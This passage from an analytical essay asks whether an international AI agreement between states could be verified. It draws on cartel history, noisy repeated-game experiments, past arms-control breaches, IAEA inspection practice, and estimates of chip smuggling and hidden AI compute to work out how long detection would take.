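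Cheating and poor monitoring broke up some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that entry and bargaining problems were more common causes. High prices attract new firms, and a deal that once suited everyone may stop doing so when costs or demand change. The repeated-game models mostly leave out both problems because they hold membership and terms fixed. For an AI agreement, entry would mean that a country or company outside the agreement built frontier systems. Members could not prevent this by watching one another more closely. Bargaining problems would arise if one member fell behind or found a new use for AI and wanted the ceiling moved.

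Detection may still matter, since cheating may have destroyed few cartels partly because successful ones worked so hard to prevent it. They set up joint sales agencies, or had members report regularly to one another or to a third party, and preferred this to fighting expensive price wars. For example, the five largest producers of citric acid ran a cartel from 1991 to 1995 in which each reported its sales every month to an executive at one of the member firms, Hoffmann-La Roche. Many cartels also had executives set policy and left routine monitoring to lower-level managers.

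Cartels that rely on self-reporting are vulnerable to members who misreport. An internal memo at a firm in one chemicals cartel included the instruction to "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business", although that cartel was largely successful anyway. Members also often leave price cuts unpunished, which the models don't account for. Cartels seem to tolerate some cheating as long as it stays small.

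### Noisier signals in the laboratory

Historical records rarely show what firms knew about one another, but in a laboratory the experimenter can control what players know. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 undergraduates play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if neither did. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 28 and the partner earned 15. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9.

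Both players saw the same number instead of their partner's choice. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had. The experimenters varied how much random noise they added to this number. They also ran two comparison treatments, one with no signal and one in which players saw their partner's choice but met a new partner every round.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means nobody cooperated and 1 means everybody always cooperated. The middle column gives the highest average payoff possible in a symmetric equilibrium.

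| Noise (standard deviation) | Highest payoff in theory | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.845 |
| 1.4 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| 5.7 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.270 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.418 |

The earlier condition for a noisy alarm reproduces the middle column. A cheater gains 3 points and loses 9 in a round of punishment, so k is 1/3 and an alarm must be more than 4/3 times as likely after a cheat as after mutual cooperation. With a standard deviation of 14.1, even the lowest numbers are only 1.22 times as likely after a cheat, so no symmetric punishment can deter cheating.

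The experiment supports the prediction that noise reduces cooperation. Payoffs fell with each increase in noise, and every difference was statistically significant. The predicted levels were less accurate, as students cooperated less than they could have when the signal was clear and more than predicted when it was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that occasional mistakes could explain both results, since a mistake usually disrupts cooperation when players are cooperating and creates some when they aren't. Some of the cooperation also didn't depend on threats, since students who met a new partner every round still reached 0.418, which was not significantly different from the result with the noisiest signal.

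Students did punish after bad luck. At three of the four noise levels, their behaviour fitted a rule of cooperating only if the latest number was above some threshold, so an unlucky number could start a punishment even if both players had cooperated. The punishment could end as soon as a better number appeared. In theory, rare and permanent punishment gives the best result, but the students punished more often and less severely.

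### Leniency and forgiveness

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested noisy evidence that can be traced to one player. Their 384 participants saw what their partner did, but the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. It told players when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so what looked like cheating might have been an accident. Games lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

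With a reversal rate of 1 in 8 and a benefit of 3 points, no equilibrium supports cooperation, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. In the other treatments, where threats can support cooperation, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. The next table shows how behaviour changed with the reversal rate when the benefit was 8 points. Leniency is the share of cases in which a player kept cooperating straight after a partner's first apparent cheat. Forgiveness is the share of cases in which a player who had stopped cooperating in response to a cheat started cooperating again.

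| Chance of reversal | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small amount of noise did not significantly change cooperation, apparently because players became more lenient. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. At the higher noise rate, cooperation fell, as the theory predicts.

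Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how well each strategy would score against the mix of strategies that players seemed to be using. Some of the results for a reversal rate of 1 in 8 are below, in points per game.

| Strategy | Benefit of 4 points | Benefit of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 8.53 | 21.04 |
| Stop forever after one cheat | 8.40 | 23.99 |
| Copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) | 8.71 | 29.01 |
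| Punish once after two cheats in a row | 8.69 | 29.67 |
| Stop forever after two bad rounds in a row | 9.03 | 27.90 |
| Always cooperate | 6.92 | 28.13 |

The left-hand treatment is the closest to the running example, because the gain from cheating equals the loss from punishment (k = 1). The most successful strategy players used there was to ignore one bad round but stop cooperating permanently after two in a row. When cooperation was worth more, it was also worthwhile to resume cooperating after a punishment. Members of an AI agreement might therefore be sensible to let a first alarm pass, even if they meant to respond harshly to the next one. The differences in the left-hand column are small, though, and the best strategy earned only 6% more than never cooperating.

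Leniency can also be exploited. If everyone punished only after two cheats in a row, a player could profit by cheating every other round. Few participants exploited this, although a player who cheated in the first round and then followed the lenient rule would have earned slightly more than players using any of the common strategies. A government planning a secret program would have more at stake than these participants and more time to look for ways to exploit leniency.

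At the other extreme, about 23% of players in the right-hand treatment seem never to have cooperated, and they earned over a quarter less than the best strategies did. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. A government convinced that its partner is cheating could get stuck in the same way, because if it raced from the start it would learn nothing about how the partner would have behaved.

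In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), players also sustained cooperation, whether they saw each other's actions, a noisy public signal or noisy private signals. With noise, they used more lenient and more complex strategies, which reduced its effect on payoffs. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues re-examined the data from the reversal experiment and found that a strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can survive in equilibrium, explained most of the behaviour previously credited to tit-for-tat. In experiments where players could see what their partner intended as well as what happened, they cooperated about as much as in games without noise. States might therefore gain as much from a credible way to explain accidents as from better detection.

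### Experiments with delay

There is less evidence about delay. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Cason and Khan (1999) in which group members contributed to a shared fund and learned exactly what the others had contributed, either promptly or after a delay. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This result may not contradict the prediction that slow evidence weakens cooperation, because the games had a fixed end and it's unclear whether players knew when it would come. If they did, the theory predicts that cooperation unravels however fast the information arrives.

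Experiments on reaction speed suggest that delay can matter a great deal, since a slow reaction has much the same effect as a long detection lag. In one experiment without noise, the median rate of cooperation reached 90% when players could change their actions almost continuously and was close to zero when they could change them only once. But Bigoni and colleagues found that fast reactions no longer helped when players saw only a noisy price. This agrees with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's argument that responding quickly to poor evidence leads to too many mistaken punishments.

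Late information can also help correct mistakes. In an experiment that Aoyagi and Fréchette review, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally falsified the payoffs that players saw. Players colluded more when the experimenters later revealed which payoffs were false than when they never did. An AI inspectorate might benefit similarly from reviewing past alarms and publishing its errors. None of these experiments tests whether holding back noisy evidence and judging it in batches improves cooperation, as the models predict.

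### From shippers and students to governments

The direction of these effects probably carries over to governments better than their size does. An agreement between the United States and China would have two main members, like the laboratory games, and Levenstein and Suslow report that collusion is easier in industries with fewer firms. The situations differ in most other respects.

Students played several games in a row and learned from them. In the first experiment, average payoffs were almost the same at every noise level in the first game and clearly different only by the third. Two governments would probably negotiate one serious AI agreement, with no practice rounds, so their behaviour might resemble the students' first game, in which noise made little difference. The students also knew the payoffs, the distribution of the noise and the chance that the game would continue, all of which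 governments would have to guess.

Leniency also cost laboratory players little. When the benefit of cooperation was 8 points, being cheated on for one round cost a player about 27 cents. The cartels had more money at stake, but a firm that lost business to a cheating partner could usually win it back. A state that waited for a second alarm might give a rival months of progress towards a lead that the state could not reverse.

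Governments also have different goals from firms. Levenstein and Suslow leave state-run cartels such as OPEC, the oil exporters' group, out of their survey because they consider models of profit-maximising firms inadequate for such cartels. States pursue economic stability and international influence as well as profit, and they have other means of enforcement. An AI agreement would fit those models even less well, because its members would be trading security rather than a product with a price.

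Finally, students in the laboratory don't have to justify a decision to forgive, whereas an official who overlooked an alarm might be accused of weakness at home. An official who ordered a race over a false alarm might never have to admit the error, because the evidence could stay secret. Leaders also leave office, and one with two years left may care little about a punishment that would begin in three, even if the country as a whole would be patient enough to comply.

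## How long have secret weapons programs stayed hidden?

Governments have secretly broken arms control agreements, and the approximate dates of several breaches are now public. We can use these dates to estimate actual detection delays, instead of relying on the assumed ones used so far. Nuclear inspectors have also spent decades working out how quickly they need to detect a violation.

### Six breaches and their dates

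In the table below, the start is the year when a state began work that its partners would have regarded as a breach. First suspicion is the year by which a foreign government had grounds for concern, as far as later disclosures show. A response counts as effective if it stopped the program, set it back or ended the agreement. All dates are approximate. The last column gives the effective discount factor for the lag from start to response, at δ = 0.98 a month. In the running example, threats deter cheating only if that factor is at least 0.5.

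| Program | Start | First suspicion | Public accusation | Effective response | Lag in years | Effective discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1979 | 1980 | 1992 | 17 | 0.02 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1990 | 1991 | 1991 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | 2002 | 2003 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2006 | 2008 | 2007 | 6 | 0.23 |
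| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | before 2009 | 2009 | 2014 | 8 | 0.14 |
| Russian 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | 2019 | 11 | 0.07 |

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1975, but kept developing the weapons the treaty banned. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious. When the United States raised the matter publicly in 1980, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that outsiders could not easily disprove. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the program ended in 1992, though people still dispute whether all the work stopped.

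Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks such promises, regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared. Elsewhere, Iraq was working on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Iraqi officials later told a UN inspection team that some of these studies dated from 1982. The program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's investigation of the 2003 Iraq War, Iraq's foreign minister described a "peaceful nuclear programme" to the UN on 7 July 1991, after two rounds of inspections. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported that Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment equipment was then destroyed or made harmless under the inspectors' supervision.

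The date of first suspicion is the least certain entry in the table, which uses 1990, when British customs officers seized parts for nuclear triggers bound for Iraq. But a physicist writing for the Nuclear Weapon Archive says he discovered in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic enrichment, and he disputes the official view that the plant was unknown before the war. Nobody seems to have independently confirmed his account.

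Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a new effort that could have become a crash program to build a bomb. The IAEA got a clear account of it only in August 1995, after more than four years of intrusive inspections.

An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002. Iran suspended enrichment under European pressure the next year but resumed it in 2006. The three-year lag is measured from the start of construction. It would be 18 years if measured from 1985, when Iran later said its centrifuge work began. Iran also argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant. Western governments had watched Iran's Fordow plant for some time before they exposed it in 2009, and an interim agreement limited its work from January 2014. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007, seven months before the United States publicly explained what the building had been.

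Russia's 9M729 is a ground-launched cruise missile that, according to the United States, flew farther than the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed. Russia denied this. American officials say the first tests took place in 2008 and that they became concerned in about 2011. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The withdrawal ended the agreement but did not remove the missiles, so it resembles the race that serves as the punishment in the basic model.

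### What the lags mean for deterrence

With the running example's payoffs and monthly δ of 0.98, a nine-year detection lag like Iraq's would make cheating worth (5 − 4 × 0.98^108) / 0.02, or about 227 points, against 150 for restraint. At that lag, deterring a state would require a δ of at least 0.9936. If the risk of collapse were the only reason to discount the future, members would have to expect the agreement to last at least 13 years.

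Every lag in the table is longer than the 34 months allowed in the example, although Natanz comes close. In the two cases where Moscow was the violator, most of the delay came after the first suspicion (13 of 17 years for the biological weapons and eight of 11 for the missile). In the Iraq, Syria and Natanz cases, an effective response followed within a year or so. In Iraq it came through a war fought for another reason, and in Syria through an air strike that few governments would risk against a nuclear power. An agreement between the United States and China would probably look more like the Moscow cases, so better surveillance alone would remove only a small part of the lag.

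The running example exaggerates how early a cheater benefits. It gives a cheater 2 extra points from the first month, but a nuclear weapons program costs money for years and yields no weapon until the end. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* estimates that Iraq would have produced large amounts of highly enriched uranium in the mid-1990s. Inspectors arrived a few years earlier, so even a slow response came in time. A secret program that gave its owner useful advantages early on would not leave others that much time to respond.

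The sample is also biased in two opposite ways. It omits programs that nobody ever discovered, whose effective discount factor is zero. The average factor in the table is 0.18, and it would fall to 0.12 if there were one undiscovered program for every two listed. South Africa shows that a program could go undiscovered. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993, although it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built them. The sample also omits states that never cheated because they expected a quick response. The table shows how long detection took after deterrence had failed, but it can't show how often deterrence worked.

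Exposure can also be partial. Israeli agents removed 55,000 pages of Iran's secret nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank critical of the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran had stopped most of the weapons work described in those files around 2003, so outsiders were still learning its details about 15 years later.

### How nuclear inspectors plan for delay

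The IAEA starts with two measures, both defined in its safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022). A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. *Conversion time* is the time needed to turn that material into finished metal bomb components, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The glossary's 2001 edition also defines *timeliness goals*, the target times for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

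| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

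The detection goals match conversion times only loosely. If the agency barely met its one-month goal for metal, it could discover a theft about three weeks after the state had finished the components. The agency may also accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

The 2001 glossary also gives reliability targets for inspectors checking a state's accounts of its material. They aim for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of a given size when they want high assurance, and 20% when low assurance is enough. They usually keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, so the likelihood ratios are at least 18 and 4, both above the minimum of 2 in the running example. (The IAEA uses β for the chance of missing a diversion, but here β is the chance of detecting one.)

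Whether a 20% chance of detection per check is enough to deter a state depends on how often inspectors check. Suppose a state diverts material just after an annual check and continues until a later check catches it, and that a race then starts immediately. With a 90% chance of detection at each check, the effective discount factor is 0.77. With a 20% chance it is 0.42, which is too low to deter. Annual checks would need at least a 27% chance of detection, but monthly checks with a 20% chance each would raise the factor to 0.91. These figures ignore false alarms.

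Higher detection probabilities take much more work. For a store of N containers, the glossary gives the number that inspectors should measure as

n = N(1 − m^(1/D)),

where m is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. With 100 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four. Inspectors would need to measure 44 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, but only six for a 20% chance.

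At plants that process material in bulk, the accounts never balance exactly because every measurement has some error. If the error in a plant's yearly balance had a standard deviation of 8 kg of plutonium, the loss of a significant quantity, which is also 8 kg, would shift the balance by one standard deviation. This evidence would be as weak as the inspectors' score in the earlier example, where a trigger of 2 caught only 16% of cheats. Inspectors could not detect 90% of such losses without better measurements or a great many false alarms.

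The agency uses interim checks during the year to look for the sudden removal of a significant quantity, and adds up the balance over a longer period to look for gradual removal. This is a practical answer to the conflict described earlier between pooling evidence and reviewing it quickly. After an alarm, inspectors investigate the discrepancy before any punishment.

None of this would have caught Iraq's program, because the enrichment work took place at undeclared sites. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the safeguards system largely missed the program and that discovering it prompted a major reform. States that accept the resulting Additional Protocol must allow inspectors into a wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours'. Allison and Herzog argue that detection tends to improve in jumps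 after such crises, while the technologies that help a state build weapons spread steadily. If so, the detection lag grows between crises, and estimates of it based on past cases may be too short.

The IAEA describes deterrence as an aim of safeguards but calls its level "essentially non-quantifiable". It expects only that better detection will deter more.

### When should inspectors visit?

Inspection games are a branch of game theory in which an inspector who can make only a limited number of visits tries to catch someone who may break a rule. They address how many inspections are enough, the question that stalled American and Soviet test-ban talks in 1963. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies a sequential version, in which the players make decisions one after another.

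Inspectors can make fewer visits if the violator cannot predict when they will come. Suppose they check a plant thoroughly at the end of each year and can make one other visit during the year. The violator wants to maximize the time between starting and being caught, and the inspectors want to minimize it. Krieger's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* analyses a contest of this kind. If the visit always comes at midyear, the violator can start on 1 January or just after the visit and have six months before being caught.

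Now let the inspector choose the date at random from the first 63% of the year, with later dates somewhat more likely. Measuring time as a fraction of the year, the probability density of a visit at time t is 1/(1 − t), for t up to 1 − 1/e. A violator who starts at time s gets, on average,

(1 − s) − (1 − 1/e) + s = 1/e of a year,

or 4.4 months. The start date cancels out, so choosing it cleverly gains nothing. Anyone who starts after the last possible visit has even less time before the annual check. The surprise visit therefore cuts the expected lag by about a quarter at no extra cost. The IAEA does use short-notice inspections on random dates, for example at some plants that make reactor fuel. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) studied unannounced inspections in two versions of such a game, one fully sequential and one only partly so. The inspector's best strategy was the same in both.

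The average detection lag matters less when detection is useless after a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a *critical time*, the longest a violation can go unnoticed before the agreement has failed in its purpose. If the critical time is one month, only monthly visits guarantee timely detection, but fewer can be enough to deter a violation. For example, if a state gains 1 point from an undetected violation and loses 1 point if caught, a 50% chance of timely detection leaves it with no expected gain from violating, so six visits a year in randomly chosen months would be enough.

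That works only if the violator can't count the visits. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months and makes it in the first month with probability q. Cheating in the first month is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q to the violator. Waiting is worth q, because a visit in the first month leaves none for the second. The inspector does best by setting q = 1/3, which makes these equal, but the violator still expects to gain a third of a point. With six visits in 12 months, the violator still expects to gain 0.18 points by cheating. An inspectorate that tossed a coin every month would also make six visits a year on average, but it would never skip a month because it had run out of visits.

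*Recursive inspection games* analyses an inspector who can make only a limited number of visits and whom the violator can observe. The rewards for successive violations can differ, since the last of a series of thefts might complete a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because the inspector doesn't know that number.

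*Imperfect Inspection Games* models inspections that can raise false alarms and violations that do more damage the longer they go undetected. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows that an inspector can gain by announcing the inspection procedure in advance. Without a commitment, an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to save the cost of inspecting, and a violator who expects that is tempted to cheat. A credible announced procedure can make compliance the best choice, even though some alarms will be false. The dates of the visits can stay secret.

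### The Iran deal and its one-year margin

The designers of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran based it on how much time they needed to respond. *Breakout time* is how long a state would take to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from its existing plants and stocks. It does not include the time needed to build the weapon. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

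The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by cutting the number of working centrifuges and limiting the country's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg, at no more than 3.67% uranium-235. Inspectors had frequent access to the enrichment plants, so they could expect to notice a violation there within days or weeks. Even the ten-month lag in the first section's example would have left two months of the year-long breakout time. Inspecting the declared plants would not reveal a secret one, so inspectors also monitored uranium production and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Disputes over access to suspicious sites were to be settled within 24 days.

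The margin disappeared without a secret breach of these limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran openly exceeded the limits from 2019 and cut back the extra monitoring in 2021. By 2024, American officials estimated its breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

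The IAEA has not been able to check that stock since the strikes. The agency told its board in November 2026 that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but the gap has lasted 17 months. The agency has also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced on 12 June 2025. Fakti's *IAEA warns about Iran* reports that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began, and that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

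The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections without condemning the attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The four Western powers pressing Iran say there is no technical obstacle to a visit. The repeated-game models assume that inspectors see as much during and after a punishment as they did before it, but in Iran the punishment made any later breach harder to detect.

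## How long could a secret AI program stay hidden?

The six arms control breaches described above went 3 to 17 years without an effective response. No similar record exists for AI, because states have not yet agreed on a limit that one of them could secretly break. The best evidence is indirect. Forecasters have modelled how many AI chips a state could divert before an agreement began, and researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers have moved past American export controls. With a few assumptions, we can calculate a detection lag from these estimates.

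### How much computing power could a state hide?

Researchers often measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

In its supplement to Plan A on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently, and that the United States carried out the plan competently. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

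The median is about 1.5 million H100e, and the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 0.75% of the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

In one branch of the story, however, the secret program has only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25%. That number is an assumption made for the story, and it falls inside the estimated interval. One of the project's members explained in the online discussion that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection. It is the amount a state could hide before the deal took effect, and the other side might later find some of those chips or the whole program.

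Astral Codex Ten uses a higher share, assuming that the cheater controls all of the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not trace. Even then, according to the essay, the group calculates that the program would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The main reason is a shortage of chips. In the 500,000 case, declared AI research would have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret program.

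A participant in the online discussion objected that a far more efficient algorithm could make even 1.5 million H100e dangerous. The project replied that ideas, unlike chips, spread to secret programs, so Plan A lets computing power grow while restricting progress in algorithms. The group also admits that its members had different intuitions about secret programs and that it remains very uncertain.

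### What does chip smuggling show about existing monitoring?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had still moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s.

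Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips allegedly diverted, reduced that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled it up for unnoticed cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated sales inside China, where reselling the chips is legal, by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each handles in a year, which gave 700,000. The final estimate combines the two and gives more weight to the first.

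Both methods depend on limited evidence. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in the public allegations, and courts have not yet tested most of the claims. Epoch's interval for the number of vendors in 2025 is 20 to 200. To allow for unnoticed cases, Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the diverted chips (interval 10% to 80%). It chose that figure partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%.

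*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. That range includes Epoch's central figure of 169,000 for the same year. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch based much of its model of the resale market on earlier CNAS work.

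If 660,000 is right, the public evidence covers at most 45% of the smuggled computing power. At the top of Epoch's interval it covers less than a fifth, and at the bottom it covers nearly everything. (The 45% is higher than the assumed 25% because some of the chips in the allegations may never have reached China.)

These figures make Plan A's estimate look optimistic. Smugglers seem to have diverted about 3% of the world's computing capacity, and even Epoch's low figure is about 1.3%, close to the top of the AI Futures Project's expected interval under a deal. Part of the difference is reasonable, because Epoch's total covers two years of smuggling instead of one and includes chips that investigators already know about. Under Plan A, both governments would also monitor the chip factories. But a government could protect a diversion better than private smugglers can, so Plan A's low numbers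 depend on monitoring that works much better than today's.

In one smuggling case, prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 through a scheme involving employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The indictment was public by the end of April 2026, no more than about a year after those shipments. American officials had blocked deliveries to the scheme's intermediary long before the charges became public, so they were responding before outsiders knew of the evidence.

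Epoch points out that catching a repeat smuggler, even late, also reveals earlier shipments. But finding smuggled chips is easier than proving that a state used them to break an agreement, since companies also buy such chips for ordinary commercial work.

### Which signals would reveal a secret program?

A state could break an agreement at a data centre inspectors know about or at one they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images, financial audits and inspections would supplement them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*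 (2026) lists 28 mechanisms and also groups those aimed at covert projects separately.

The table groups the main signals by speed and by how often they would probably raise a false alarm about an honest state. Nobody has measured false-alarm rates for an AI agreement, so that column is a rough judgement based on how each signal works.

| Signal | Speed | False alarms | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
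| Satellite images and power use | Days or weeks for large sites | Many, until someone visits the site | Now |
| Inspection of declared sites | Depends on the schedule of visits | Few | Now |
| Chip accounting | Probably months, as records arrive | Many small discrepancies, few large ones | Partly now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Unpredictable | Some, from mistakes or malice | Within about a year |
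| National intelligence | Unpredictable | Hard for other parties to judge | Now |
| Chip security features and attached devices | Almost immediate | Unknown | After years of research |

The fastest signals available today are the weakest evidence of wrongdoing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence services could locate large data centres within days or weeks. It says that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that the services could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100e.

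Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, a program with 500,000 H100e at a single site would need about 650 MW.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. This threshold rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

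Once inspectors find a data centre, they must still determine whether it is breaking the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, nearly all of them presumably legitimate. If 1,000 honest sites each had a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious in any month, inspectors would have at least one false lead in 63% of months. If they visited every suspicious site and wrongly condemned one in 200 of the honest ones, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.5% a month.

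Chip accounting tracks AI chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

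Knowing a chip's owner doesn't always reveal its location. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, and those it has identified hold about 15% of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, which uses public data on more than 500 systems, estimates that its dataset captures only 10% to 20% of the total. Governments could learn much more by requiring owners to report. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A claims that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in large data centres that states could declare.

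According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors could also install cameras to check that no chips leave. A visit can show that chips are missing or that a known site is doing undeclared work. But as in Iraq, finding an undeclared site requires information from outside the declared system.

That information often comes from people, since a secret program needs engineers, technicians and officials, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up because both have precedents. Their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about the program, how loyal they were and how well they could lie. A government can gather national intelligence without the other side's permission, but third parties would find it hard to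 verify.

Monitoring through the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could circumvent the chip-based layers until research has advanced substantially. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives two to five more years as the most relevant estimate for such mechanisms, although retrofitting existing chips would hopefully take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Astral Codex Ten also gives one to two years for the technology that Plan A needs. Rodriguez and Cox report a cost of single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

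The field of AI verification is small. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a two-day workshop in Berkeley, says that people in the field had lacked meetings where they could agree on priorities and divide up the work. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended another workshop in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely mainly on inspections, chip records, informants and intelligence.

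### What would these detection rates mean for deterrence?

Epoch's assumed detection share is the easiest of these estimates to use in the earlier model. About three quarters of the smuggled computing power moved in 2025, so suppose that this share, 25%, is the chance of detecting a diversion within a year. If the monthly chance is constant, the detection rate β is 2.4% a month.

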